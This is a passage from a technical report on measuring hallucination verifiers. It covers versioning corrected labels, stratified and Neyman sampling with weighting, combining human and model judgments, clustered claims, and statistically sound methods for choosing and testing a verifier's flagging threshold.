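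Annotators can also use a "disputed" label to avoid hard decisions, so they should have to give a reason for using it. If many of the reasons concern rounding or common knowledge, the team should add a ruling to the guideline and relabel those claims. Claims of these two kinds make up about 30% of GrayFacts. A ruling is less likely to help with a sentence that has two meanings.

Cleaner training labels are worth having, since noisy ones lowered the fine-tuned Mistral detector's F1 from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643 in Chen and colleagues' tests. A team can let models change these labels. Nahum and colleagues tried removing training examples whose labels differed from the models' labels, and also tried replacing those labels with the models' labels. Replacing them worked better when the models were highly confident, probably because it kept more examples. Switching labels at random did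 more harm than removing examples at random. But a team shouldn't switch test labels automatically, because that would build the models' mistakes into the standard for judging verifiers.

### Keeping versions of the labels

Correcting labels changes a verifier's score even if the verifier stays the same. MiniCheck 7B scored 73.4 on Seo and colleagues' original labels and 81.2 on ClearFacts. A team that changes its prompt and cleans its labels at the same time could easily credit the prompt with an improvement that came from the labels.

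The solution is to save each release of the dataset as a numbered version that nobody edits. For every label that changes between versions, the record should include:

- the old and new labels
- the reason for the change and the passage that settled it
- the reviewer who made the decision
- the model or person whose objection prompted it
- the version of the guideline that applied.

The team should report the label version with every score. It should also save the verifiers' outputs so that it can rescore older verifiers on the new labels without running them again. If the team chose a threshold using the old labels, it should choose the threshold again on the corrected calibration set and then measure the result on the corrected test set.

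Huang and colleagues' maintenance plan includes saved versions and published lists of changes. They recognize that repeated updates could gradually fit the labels to the tendencies of the models that propose them. Specialists are to review the labels again once changes have affected more than 5% of the verdicts.

A team should finish auditing the labels in a test set and save the audited version before it sees any candidate verifier's score. If it starts looking for wrong labels only after its preferred verifier scores badly, it will mostly find labels that counted against that verifier.

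## Choosing which responses to label

A system may write 10,000 responses in a week while its team can label only 400. Which 400 the team chooses affects how many errors it finds and how it must calculate the error rates afterwards.

The most straightforward choice is a simple random sample. A program lists every response from a fixed period and draws 400 of them, giving each the same chance of selection. Annotators label all 400, including the long and tedious ones, because replacing those with easier responses would bias the sample. Every label then counts equally, and the share of unsupported responses in the sample directly estimates their prevalence over the whole period.

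Random sampling works badly when errors are rare. If 2% of responses are unsupported, a random sample of 400 will contain about eight errors, with a 4% chance of three or fewer. With eight errors, each one the verifier misses lowers its measured detection rate by 12.5 percentage points.

Labelling only the responses that a verifier flags will find plenty of errors, but the labels can measure only precision, because they include none of the errors the verifier passed. Labelling only the responses that users complain about will also find plenty of errors, but it leaves out those that users didn't notice. Stratified sampling can find more errors than random sampling while still covering every kind of response.

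### Sorting responses into strata

In stratified sampling, the team sorts all its responses into separate groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. It can sample some strata more heavily than others, as long as it takes some labels from every stratum and keeps track of how many. The sorting can use only information that the team has before labelling:

- Domain and question type often matter, as they do in TRIVIA+.
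- Context length can affect both the number of errors and how well the verifier catches them.
- The generating model matters if several models share the traffic.
- Word overlap with the context helps to find the errors that verifiers miss because the wording is copied. Godbole and Jia measured overlap as the share of a claim's two-word sequences that also appear in the source, and sorted claims into five groups by it.
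- The verifier's own score is usually the best guide to where the errors are.

Strata can also guarantee enough labels for a small but important group. If 3% of questions are about medication, a random sample of 400 will include about 12 of them, too few to draw conclusions about medication separately. The team can make medication a stratum and set a minimum of, say, 50 labels.

It's easy to create too many strata. Six domains, three context lengths and ten score bands make 180 strata, which leaves about two labels for each. Stratifying by one or two of these characteristics is usually enough.

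### Dividing the labels between strata

Suppose there are *N* responses in total and *N*ₕ in stratum *h*. The stratum's population weight is its share of all responses, *W*ₕ = *N*ₕ / *N*. If *p*ₕ is the share of the stratum that is unsupported, the overall rate is the weighted sum:

overall rate = Σ *W*ₕ*p*ₕ

The team estimates each *p*ₕ from the *n*ₕ labels it takes in that stratum. The standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's random error, is:

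standard error = √( Σ *W*ₕ² *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) / *n*ₕ )

Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the *n* labels as it has of the responses:

*n*ₕ = *nW*ₕ

Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, also takes account of how mixed each stratum is:

*n*ₕ = *n* × *W*ₕ*s*ₕ / Σ *W*ⱼ*s*ⱼ, where *s*ₕ = √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ))

Here *s*ₕ is the standard deviation of the labels within the stratum. It is 0 if every response in the stratum has the same label, in which case a single label would be enough. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half the responses are unsupported.

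As an example, suppose a team sorts 10,000 responses into three bands by verifier score and has 400 labels to spend.

| Score band | Responses | Share unsupported | Unsupported responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 60% | 300 |
| Middle | 1,500 | 15% | 225 |
| High | 8,000 | 1% | 80 |
| Total | 10,000 | 6.05% | 605 |

For Neyman allocation, *W*ₕ*s*ₕ is 0.05 × 0.490 = 0.0245 in the low band, 0.15 × 0.357 = 0.0536 in the middle band and 0.80 × 0.0995 = 0.0796 in the high band. These add up to 0.1577, so the low band gets 0.0245 / 0.1577 of the 400 labels, or 62.

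| Method | Labels in the low, middle and high bands | Unsupported responses found, on average | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 20, 60 and 320 | 24 | 1.19 points |
| Proportional | exactly 20, 60 and 320 | 24 | 0.99 points |
| Neyman | 62, 136 and 202 | 60 | 0.79 points |

Proportional allocation finds no more errors than random sampling, but it gives a better estimate because it fixes the number of low-scoring responses at 20, while a random sample might include 12 or 28. Neyman allocation finds two and a half times as many errors, and a simple random sample would need about 915 labels to match its precision in estimating the overall rate.

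Neyman allocation depends on the error rate in each band, which the team doesn't know before labelling. It has to estimate these rates from older labels, a small pilot or the verifier's scores.

### Errors in the high band

Labelling responses from the high band is worth the money even though only one in a hundred contains an error, because the band holds 80 of the 605 errors. If the team sets its threshold at the top of the middle band, the verifier misses those 80 errors, so its true detection rate is 525 / 605, or 87%, but a team that skipped the high band would measure 100%.

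Even with the 202 labels in the Neyman allocation, labellers find only about two of the 80 errors on average. There is a 13% chance that they find none, in which case the verifier again appears to catch every error.

Neyman allocation as calculated here is the best way to estimate the overall rate, but it isn't always best for the detection rate, which a team needs to choose a threshold. The next table gives approximate standard errors, in percentage points, for the overall rate and for the detection rate at two thresholds. It also includes an allocation halfway between proportional and Neyman, with 41, 98 and 261 labels.

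| Method | Overall rate | Detection rate when flagging only the low band (true value 50%) | Detection rate when flagging the low and middle bands (true value 87%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 1.19 | 10.2 | 6.9 |
| Proportional | 0.99 | 8.1 | 6.7 |
| Halfway | 0.83 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| Neyman | 0.79 | 6.5 | 8.1 |

Neyman allocation does best when the verifier flags only the low band, but does worse than a simple random sample when it flags the middle band too. At that higher threshold, the uncertainty comes mostly from the number of errors in the high band, and the ideal allocation puts 348 of the 400 labels there. A team that hasn't chosen its threshold can't know which column applies, so the halfway allocation is a sensible compromise because it is never far from the best.

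### Weighting the results

If a team samples some strata more heavily than others, it has to weight the labels when it calculates error rates. Each label represents *N*ₕ / *n*ₕ responses, which in the Neyman allocation is about 8 in the low band (500 / 62), 11 in the middle band and 40 in the high band. The team adds up these weights instead of counting labels.

The difference can be large. This table assumes that the verifier flags the low and middle bands and that the sample contains exactly the expected number of errors.

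| Measure | Counting every label equally | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 15% | 6% |
| Detection rate | 97% | 87% |
| False alarm rate | 41% | 16% |
| Precision | 29% | 26% |

The unweighted detection rate is too high because the sample has relatively few of the errors that the verifier misses. The unweighted false alarm rate is also too high, because the sample has relatively few of the easy supported responses that the verifier passes. A team using the unweighted figures might reject the current threshold because of its apparent 41% false alarm rate and pick a lower one, at which the verifier misses more errors. Each record should therefore include its stratum and its chance of selection, so that later users can apply the weights.

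The team can also use the weights to test a different verifier on the same labels, but the results may be very imprecise. Suppose a new verifier is good at catching the errors in the old one's high band. The sample contains about two of those errors, each with a weight of 40, so the new verifier's measured detection rate depends heavily on two responses. If the team already knows which verifiers it wants to compare, it should score all the responses with each of them before sampling. It can then make a stratum of the responses on which the verifiers disagree and sample it heavily, while still labelling some on which they agree.

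### Testing the methods on 19 question-answering systems

Real scores are messier than the three bands in the example. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, October 2026) tested these methods on data that already had all its human labels. The main test used AttributedQA, a dataset in which 19 systems answer the same 1,000 questions and cite evidence. Five people decided by majority vote whether the evidence supports each answer, and an automatic verifier scored each answer. The researchers hid the human labels, used each sampling method to choose 250 per system to reveal, and compared the estimated support rate with the true one. They repeated this thousands of times.

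Sorting the answers into ten equal bands by score, then sampling from each band in proportion to its size, made the estimates much more accurate. For a system called Post-7, the average squared error of a simple random sample was almost three times as large. A random sample would have needed about 500 labels to match the accuracy of 250 stratified ones. Shuffling the scores so that they carried no information removed the benefit.

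The researchers then used the scores a second time, to correct the estimate. If the sampled answers in a band score higher than the band's average, the correction slightly lowers the estimated support rate. In the study's main comparisons, which also covered three datasets of human preferences between responses, even the best possible linear correction reduced squared error by only 1.00% to 5.27%. Finding that correction required all the hidden labels, so a real team would usually gain less. The correction helps little because narrow bands already group answers with similar scores.

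Unequal allocation had much larger effects. The researchers used the verifier's scores to guess how mixed each band was, and put more labels in the bands that seemed more mixed. Squared error fell for 13 of the 19 systems and rose for the other six, with changes ranging from a 49.5% fall to a 71.7% rise.

For the system with the 71.7% rise, scores in the top band were very close to 1, which suggested that practically all of those answers were supported, so the rule cut the band from 25 labels to five. But people had judged only 77% of those answers to be supported, and the rule removed most of the labels that could have revealed the verifier's errors. For the system with the 49.5% fall, the answers within each of the five lowest bands all had the same human label, so moving labels out of those bands did no harm.

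A team can run a pilot to learn from real labels where the mixed bands are, but this doesn't reliably solve the problem. Liu and colleagues used about 50 of the 250 labels for a pilot. Allocations learned from it beat proportional allocation for 14 of the 19 systems but nearly doubled the squared error for two of the others. Allocations based on scores alone beat the learned ones for all 19 systems. Averaging the two beat using scores alone for 17 systems, but in only one of eight comparisons on the preference datasets.

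Using earlier labels to choose which responses to label next also makes the usual margins of error too narrow. For the averaged allocation, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so 88% to 94% of the time, depending on the system.

Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional allocation in five to ten score bands, or fewer if the budget is small. The team should fix the bands and the number of labels in each before annotation. This is good advice for a team with no earlier labels, and the detection rates in the three-band example also support it. The study measured how well each method estimated systems' support rates and ranked the systems, so it doesn't directly show which method is best for choosing a verifier's threshold.

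### How many human labels a model can replace

Another way to stretch a budget is to have a model judge every response, have people label a sample, and combine the two. In May 2026, Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, worked out how many human labels this takes. Suppose a team wants an estimate as precise as *n*\* human labels alone would give, and a model judges *N* responses. Kim's formula can be rearranged to give the number of human labels needed:

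*n* = *N*(1 − *R*²) / (*N*/*n*\* − *R*²)

*R*² is the share of the variation in human labels that the model's judgments predict, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). If *R*² is 0.70 and the model judges 2,000 responses, 65 human labels are as good as 200 without the model. Having the model judge more responses helps less and less, because the number of human labels needed can't fall below *n*\*(1 − *R*²), which is 60 here.

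An *R*² of 0.70 is optimistic for a grounding verifier. When 10% of claims are unsupported, the verifier from the beginning of this report, with its 80% detection rate and 10% false alarm rate, has an *R*² of only about 0.31, so the team would need about 142 human labels instead of 65. Kim warns that a small or unrepresentative pilot can make *R*² look too high, which leads to too few labels, and suggests planning with a deliberately low value.

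Kim also considers putting more human labels where the model is less reliable. In one example, *R*² is 0.8 for 500 responses and 0.3 for another 500, and the target is the precision that 200 human labels would give. The best allocation needs 94 labels and sampling both groups at the same rate needs about 101, so the realistic saving is about 7%. A poor allocation that puts most labels where the model is reliable needs 195. Across Kim's other examples, the saving over equal sampling ranges from about 2% to 12.9%, and it is largest when the model is much more reliable in one group than in the other. The formula assumes that human labels vary equally in both groups, which would be badly wrong for score bands in which 60% and 1% of responses are unsupported.

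Free software can handle most of these calculations. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) describes GLIDE, a Python library that can draw proportional, Neyman and several other kinds of sample. One option, active sampling, gives a response a higher chance of selection when the model is less sure of its judgment. The library weights each label by one divided by that chance, so a response with a 5% chance of selection counts for 20.

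GLIDE combines human and model labels by taking the error rate calculated from the model's labels for all the responses and correcting it with the human-labelled sample. In a test on 568 conversations with AI assistants, a model judged about 65.5% of them to be risky, while experts judged 52.5% to be risky. With 100 of the experts' labels, GLIDE could estimate the model's bias and remove it. The resulting estimate was as precise as one made from 143 to 157 human labels alone. Stratifying by subject did at least as well as active sampling and needed no measure of the model's confidence.

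This gain overlaps with the gain from score bands. On Liu and colleagues' preference datasets, corrections reduced squared error by up to 38% without score bands, but by almost nothing with ten. A team that already stratifies by score therefore shouldn't expect another 50% saving from GLIDE. Risky conversations were very common in GLIDE's test, so the saving could be quite different when 2% of responses are unsupported.

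GLIDE's version of Neyman allocation uses the model's labels to measure how mixed a stratum is. If the model gives only yes-or-no verdicts and judges everything in a stratum to be supported, the formula gives that stratum no labels, however many errors the model has missed there. The team should therefore set a minimum for every stratum. Merad and colleagues suggest at least 50 labels in each for the library's standard intervals, and offer another method for smaller samples.

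Shen, Balashankar and colleagues also use bands of a model's confidence in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). Within each band, they estimate the failure rate together with the model's error rates, which they restrict to a plausible range based on the human labels. They then weight the bands by size. This reduced squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative they tried, mostly when there were few human labels. They make the bands equal in size, as Liu and colleagues do. When errors are rare, equal bands can be too wide at the bottom of the scale. If the team in the three-band example used ten equal bands, its 500 low-scoring responses would share a band with 500 from the middle.

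### Samples enriched with errors

Some public datasets are deliberately enriched, meaning that they contain far more errors than normal use would produce. Annotators find more errors per hour in an enriched sample, and it's useful for discovering a verifier's weaknesses, improving its prompt or comparing several verifiers on hard cases. However, the way the responses were selected determines the prevalence of errors in the sample, and this affects any precision measured on it.

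For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues first had their largest model answer the questions. They compared its answers with the original datasets' reference answers using ROUGE, which measures shared wording on a scale from 0 to 1. They kept the questions on which the model scored below 0.1, because they expected answers unlike the reference to contain more errors. They then had two other models answer those questions.

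The filter compares the response with the reference answer rather than with the context. A response can give the right answer in different words and pass the filter, while one that repeats the reference answer but adds an invented detail may be excluded. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset may contain too few subtle errors like this added detail. They found little difference in the detectors' performance between responses with very low overlap (below 0.01) and the rest. But all these responses had overlap below 0.1, so the comparison doesn't show how the detectors would perform on responses that the filter removed.

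Bao and colleagues selected articles for FaithBench by how many of their summaries detectors disagreed on. Each article had summaries from ten models, and five detectors judged every summary. The researchers kept 115 articles with at least seven disputed summaries each. After they removed articles that were garbled or required specialist knowledge of sport, 66 articles and 660 summaries remained.

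This selection automatically lowers the five detectors' scores. Whenever they disagree about a summary, at least one of them must be wrong, and the selection leaves out most of the summaries that they all judged correctly. Three versions of MiniCheck, which played no part in the selection, had balanced accuracies of only 50% to 55%, so the poor results on FaithBench must also reflect how difficult the summaries are. Bao and colleagues warn that their error rates and rankings apply only to such difficult summaries. The dataset also has few errors that all five detectors would miss, because unanimous verdicts don't count as disagreement.

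Other datasets, such as HaluEval's question-answering part, have equal numbers of supported and unsupported records. A builder can also balance natural responses by labelling a large random sample and then discarding supported ones at random. The detection rate and false alarm rate remain valid, because each is calculated within one class, but balancing inflates precision. If the team in the three-band example had labels for all 10,000 responses and kept the 605 unsupported ones and 605 supported ones, precision would appear to be 85% instead of 26%. The team can correct this by using the real prevalence in the earlier formula for precision.

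Selecting responses by score, overlap or disagreement changes the detection rate and false alarm rate too, so knowing the real prevalence isn't enough to correct the results. The team also needs each response's chance of selection. Even that can't correct results from TRIVIA+ or FaithBench, because the responses their filters removed had no chance of selection and so have no labels to weight. A team that also wants to test hard cases should keep a separate enriched set for them and choose its threshold on a weighted sample.

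### Claims from the same response

A dataset of 700 labelled sentences from 100 responses contains less information than one of 700 sentences from 700 responses, because sentences from the same response form a cluster. If a model misreads a table, several sentences in its response may be wrong for the same reason, and a verifier that misses one of these errors will probably miss the others.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard way to measure this loss. The design effect is the real variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if every label were independent. When all clusters are the same size, it is approximately:

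design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*B* − 1)

*B* is the number of labels in each cluster. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, is the share of variation that comes from differences between clusters. It is 1 if sentences from the same response always have the same result, and close to 0 if they are no more alike than sentences from different responses. The effective sample size is the number of labels divided by the design effect, and margins of error are multiplied by its square root.

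If *ρ* is 0.2 and each of the 100 responses has seven sentences, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.2. The 700 labels then give about as much precision as 318 independent ones, and the margin of error is 48% wider than it would be if all 700 were independent.

Larger clusters can reduce the effective sample size more. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, four models each answered 120 prompts five times, giving 2,400 answers in clusters of 20, one cluster per prompt. The intraclass correlation was 0.258 and the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones.

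Clusters often sit inside larger ones. RAGTruth has six responses to each context, and FaithBench has ten summaries of each article, so all the sentences about one article may be related. The simplest remedy is to treat everything based on the same document as one cluster and use a bootstrap. A program draws documents at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original sample, then recalculates the detection rate using all the labels for each document drawn. The spread of the results over a thousand or more repetitions shows how uncertain the original rate is. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that resamples whole clusters this way.

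*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard confidence intervals, including ones adjusted for clustering, can fail on datasets with fewer than a few hundred items. The problem is worse when errors are rare, because 60 unsupported sentences might come from only 15 responses.

Clustering can help when a team compares two verifiers. If both judge the same records, a hard document lowers both scores, and much of its effect cancels out when the team subtracts one score from the other. *Who Gets Named* makes the same point about four models that answered the same prompts. The team should therefore calculate the difference within each bootstrap sample rather than compare two separate margins of error.

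None of this means that a team should label only one sentence per response. Reading the context takes most of an annotator's time, so further sentences from the same response are cheap. If reading the context costs *c*₁ and judging each sentence costs *c*₂, the most economical number of sentences per response is:

*m* = √( (*c*₁ / *c*₂) × (1 − *ρ*) / *ρ* )

If reading the context takes ten minutes, checking each sentence takes one minute and *ρ* is 0.2, *m* is about 6, close to the length of a typical RAGTruth response. If reading the context takes only one minute, *m* falls to 2. But if the product blocks whole responses, annotators have to check every sentence, whatever the value of *m*.

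## How many labels a threshold needs

The number of labels depends on what happens when the verifier flags something, because each use makes a different mistake expensive.

If a flag blocks the response, a false alarm denies the user a good answer. A shopping site would probably limit the false alarm rate and catch as many errors as it can within that limit. A hospital might instead insist on catching 95% of errors and accept the resulting false alarms. If a flag only adds a warning, precision matters most, since readers who find that most warnings are wrong will start ignoring them.

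If a flag sends the response to a person, the scarce resource is the reviewers' time. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, study this problem for AI-written mathematical proofs, where valid proofs are rare and experts read whatever the verifier lets through. They limit the share of valid proofs that the verifier wrongly rejects, then try to minimize the number of bad proofs the experts have to read. In a grounding system, the rare items that people need to see are the unsupported responses. With *p* for prevalence, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false alarm rate, their formula becomes:

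reviews per error found = 1 + (1 − *p*)*f* / (*pd*)

The number of reviews needed to find one error is 1 divided by precision. At 5% prevalence, a verifier with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate requires 3.1 reviews for each error found. Halving the false alarm rate would reduce that to 2.1. Nie and colleagues point out that moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other. If no threshold gives a tolerable number of reviews, the team needs a better verifier.

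A team that only wants to report how often its system makes unsupported statements can tolerate many verifier mistakes on individual statements if it knows the verifier's error rates well enough to correct the reported rate.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

Suppose a missed error costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*. If a claim has probability *s* of being supported, passing it costs (1 − *s*)*M* on average and flagging it costs *sF*. Flagging is cheaper when:

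*s* < *M* / (*M* + *F*)

If a missed error is five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 5/6, or about 0.83. If a person reads every flag, correct flags take time too, and the threshold becomes 1 − *R*/*M*, where *R* is the burden of reading a flag and *M* is the harm from a missed error. With *M* at 5 and *R* at 1, the threshold is 0.8.

This shortcut works only if the score is a calibrated probability for the claims the verifier will check. Otherwise the team has to try different thresholds on labelled records and add up the losses from errors at each one. The example below uses twelve invented claims.

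| Label | Verifier scores |
|---|---|
| Unsupported | 0.05, 0.12, 0.31, 0.56 |
| Supported | 0.20, 0.38, 0.45, 0.63, 0.74, 0.82, 0.90, 0.97 |

Two thresholds can give different results only if a score lies between them, so there are at most 13 to try. The next table shows seven of them, again with a missed error costing 5 and a false alarm costing 1. The last column applies the same detection and false alarm rates to 1,000 claims, 5% of them unsupported. The expected cost per claim is *p*(1 − *d*)*M* + (1 − *p*)*fF*.

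| Threshold | Errors caught, of 4 | False alarms, of 8 | Cost in the sample | Cost per 1,000 claims at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 20 | 250 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 125 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 244 |
| 0.35 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 181 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 419 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 356 |
| 0.70 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 475 |

A threshold of 0.60 gives the lowest expected loss in the sample, where a third of the items are unsupported. At 5% prevalence, that threshold gives a higher expected loss than flagging nothing. The best threshold at that prevalence is 0.15, which misses half the errors but raises no false alarms. A team that sweeps thresholds on an enriched dataset therefore has to use the real prevalence when it calculates expected loss.

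Twelve claims are far too few to set a threshold. If the annotators had labelled the claim that scored 0.56 as supported, the best threshold for the sample would have dropped from 0.60 to 0.35.

In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) point out that minimizing the expected cost doesn't guarantee anything about either error rate. They prefer to limit the rate of the more serious error and then minimize the other. Many teams will also find this easier, because most can say how many missed errors they would tolerate, but few can assign a cost to one.

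### Why the same records cannot choose and measure

The threshold of 0.15 produced no false alarms on eight supported claims. The sweep chose it partly for that reason, so the result is weak evidence that the verifier will raise few false alarms in future. Some thresholds do well on a particular sample by luck, and a search for the best result tends to find them.

Tong and colleagues measured this effect by simulating 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points each. In each dataset, they chose the most permissive threshold whose observed error rate for the more serious mistake was at most 5%. The chosen threshold's true error rate was above 5% in about half of the datasets. Cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and averages the results, did no better.

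The effect grows when a team also tries different prompts. Suppose 20 versions of a prompt all truly catch 90% of errors, and the team tests each on 50 unsupported claims. If their mistakes are independent, the top-scoring version has about a 90% chance of catching at least 48 of the 50, or 96%. In practice the versions will share many mistakes, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it.

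The usual remedy is to choose the verifier, prompt and threshold on the calibration set, then run that combination once on the test set. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), evaluation tools that use a language model as a judge rarely keep these two sets apart. If the team changes the threshold after seeing the test result, the test set has become part of the calibration set, and the team needs new test data.

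### How many unsupported records to test

Suppose the threshold is fixed and the team wants to show that the verifier misses fewer than 5% of unsupported claims. If it missed 5%, it would catch all of *n* independent unsupported claims with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 claims and 4.8% for 59. So if the verifier catches all 59, the team can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5%.

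If the verifier misses one, the team needs a larger sample to make the same claim. The chance of at most one miss is:

0.95ⁿ + *n* × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹

If one miss is allowed, the chance that a verifier with a 5% miss rate passes first drops below 5% at *n* = 93 claims. With two misses allowed, the test needs 124 claims, and with four it needs 181. The team has to decide how many misses to allow before testing. If it starts with 59 claims and adds more whenever the verifier fails, it gives a bad verifier several chances to pass.

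| Highest acceptable miss rate | Unsupported claims needed with no misses | With one miss | Random sample with enough errors for no misses, on average, at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 580 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 1,180 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 2,980 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 5,980 |

At 5% prevalence, a random sample of 1,180 claims contains 59 unsupported ones on average, but it will often contain fewer. A 95% chance of getting at least 59 requires a sample of about 1,450. Stratified sampling can find the same number with less labelling, but the team then has to weight the results, and the simple binomial numbers no longer apply directly.

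These are also the minimum sample sizes, and a good verifier will often fail a test this small. A verifier with a true miss rate of 2% has a 30% chance of catching all 59 unsupported claims. With 181 unsupported claims and four misses allowed, its chance of passing rises to 70%.

All these numbers are for independent claims. With the design effect of 2.2 from the earlier clustering example, 59 independent claims are equivalent to about 130 clustered ones.

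Many verifiers are nowhere near a 95% detection rate, so their developers need an estimate rather than a pass. For a margin of error *e* at 95% confidence, the number of unsupported claims is roughly:

*n* = 1.96² × *d*(1 − *d*) / *e*²

If the detection rate is about 80%, estimating it to within five percentage points requires 246 unsupported claims, and estimating it to within three points requires 683. The same formulas apply to the false alarm rate, but with supported claims. A random sample usually contains plenty of supported claims, so the number of unsupported claims needed to estimate the detection rate normally determines the size of the dataset.

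### Testing several thresholds

The figure of 59 applies to one threshold chosen in advance. If a team tests 20 inadequate verifiers or prompts, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Different thresholds on a single score give mostly the same verdicts, so testing several of them carries less risk. The risk can still be serious for a measure such as precision, which goes up and down as the threshold moves.

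The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 candidates, each has to pass at 0.25%, which requires 117 unsupported claims instead of 59, with no misses.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a general method for choosing settings with a statistical guarantee. Where it applies, the paper recommends a less wasteful approach called fixed-sequence testing. A team using it lists its thresholds in order before looking at the calibration labels, starting with the one most likely to meet the target. It then tests each at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. Every threshold that passed is acceptable.

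The next table shows an invented example with 100 unsupported claims and a target of missing fewer than 10% of errors. The highest threshold comes first because it flags the most claims.

| Threshold | Errors missed, of 100 | Chance of so few misses if the true rate were 10% | Bonferroni (limit 1%) | Fixed sequence (limit 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.003% | Pass | Pass |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.03% | Pass | Pass |
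| 0.7 | 3 | 0.8% | Pass | Pass |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2.4% | Fail | Pass |
| 0.5 | 7 | 20.6% | Fail | Fail, so stop |

Fixed-sequence testing lets the team use 0.6, while Bonferroni allows nothing below 0.7. The lower threshold will usually raise fewer false alarms.

The five tests, each at 5%, together carry at most a 5% risk of accepting a bad threshold. Testing stops at the first failure, so the team can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Any later mistakes can happen only after that one, so they don't increase the chance of making at least one mistake.

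The argument fails if the team orders the list after seeing the results, because the team could then put a lucky threshold first. The order is obvious for the detection rate, because the verifier can never catch more errors at a lower threshold. Prompts have no obvious order, so the team would have to rank them using separate data.

*Trust or Escalate* (2024) applies fixed-sequence testing to language models that judge which of two responses people would prefer. The procedure starts by accepting only judgments with a confidence of at least 0.999, then lowers the threshold step by step until the test can no longer show that disagreement with people is below the target. A team could use the same procedure to decide which of a grounding verifier's verdicts to accept automatically and which to send to a person.

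### Reading a threshold from sorted scores

With a single score, a team can skip the list and take the threshold straight from the calibration data. Tong and colleagues' order-statistic rule does this. (An order statistic is a value identified by its rank, such as the second highest.) To limit missed errors, the team:

1. Collects verifier scores for *n* unsupported claims and sorts them from lowest to highest.
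2. Finds the largest number of misses, *m*, for which the binomial chance of *m* or fewer misses is at most 5% when the true miss rate is at the limit.
3. Sets the threshold so that the verifier flags every score up to and including the one at rank *n* − *m*.

With a 5% limit and 59 claims, *m* is 0, so the threshold is the highest score. With 93 claims it is the second highest, and with 200 it is the fifth highest. The chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% is then at most 5%, for any verifier and any score distribution.

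The minimum sample falls to 45 if the team accepts 90% confidence, or to 29 if it keeps 95% confidence but allows a 10% miss rate. (Tong and colleagues' paper prints these two minimums the wrong way round.)

Sadhuka and colleagues use the same rule to limit false alarms, but take the scores from successful tasks instead. If there are too few successful tasks, their program sets a threshold that never flags anything, which meets the limit but is useless. Similarly, when the rule is used to limit missed errors, too few unsupported claims result in a verifier that flags everything.

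This rule accounts for the team's use of the data to choose the threshold, so it can guarantee one error rate from the calibration set alone, but not the other. If the team set the threshold using only unsupported records, the team can measure the false alarm rate on supported records, as long as they come from other documents. In practice, a separate test set is simpler and also shows whether the whole system works as planned.

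Split conformal calibration is a similar method that needs fewer labels but gives a weaker guarantee. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the general method. To catch 95% of errors, the team sorts the scores of the *n* unsupported claims from lowest to highest, multiplies *n* + 1 by 0.95, rounds up, and sets the threshold at the score with that rank. With 19 unsupported claims, the rank is 19, so the threshold is the highest score.

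The verifier then has at least a 95% chance of flagging a new unsupported claim, averaged over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. But the team draws only one set, and with 19 claims there is a 38% chance that the resulting threshold flags fewer than 95% of unsupported claims. With 59 claims, the conformal threshold is the 57th score, and the chance of flagging fewer than 95% is 43%.

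With more labels, the rate a threshold achieves is usually closer to its target. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 labels, which would usually put the achieved rate between 88% and 92% for a 90% target. If the target is a detection rate, all 1,000 labels must be for unsupported claims. When 5% of claims are unsupported, finding that many requires labelling about 20,000 randomly chosen claims.

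| Method | Fewest unsupported claims for a 95% detection rate | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial test of one fixed threshold | 59 | With 95% confidence, this threshold catches at least 95% of errors |
| Fixed-sequence testing | 59 | With 95% confidence, every threshold that passed does |
| Order-statistic rule | 59 | With 95% confidence, the chosen threshold does |
| Split conformal calibration | 19 | Thresholds chosen this way catch at least 95% of errors on average |

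All four need correct labels and independent claims from the population the verifier will check, so a change in the system can invalidate them.

A guarantee about one error rate can't make a poor verifier useful. Sinha used conformal calibration to set the thresholds for the similarity detector that caught about 95% of HaluEval's errors but also flagged every supported answer. Sinha's formula also rounds the rank in the wrong direction. This hardly matters with about 600 calibration examples, but with 20 it would raise the average miss rate from 4.8% to 9.5%.

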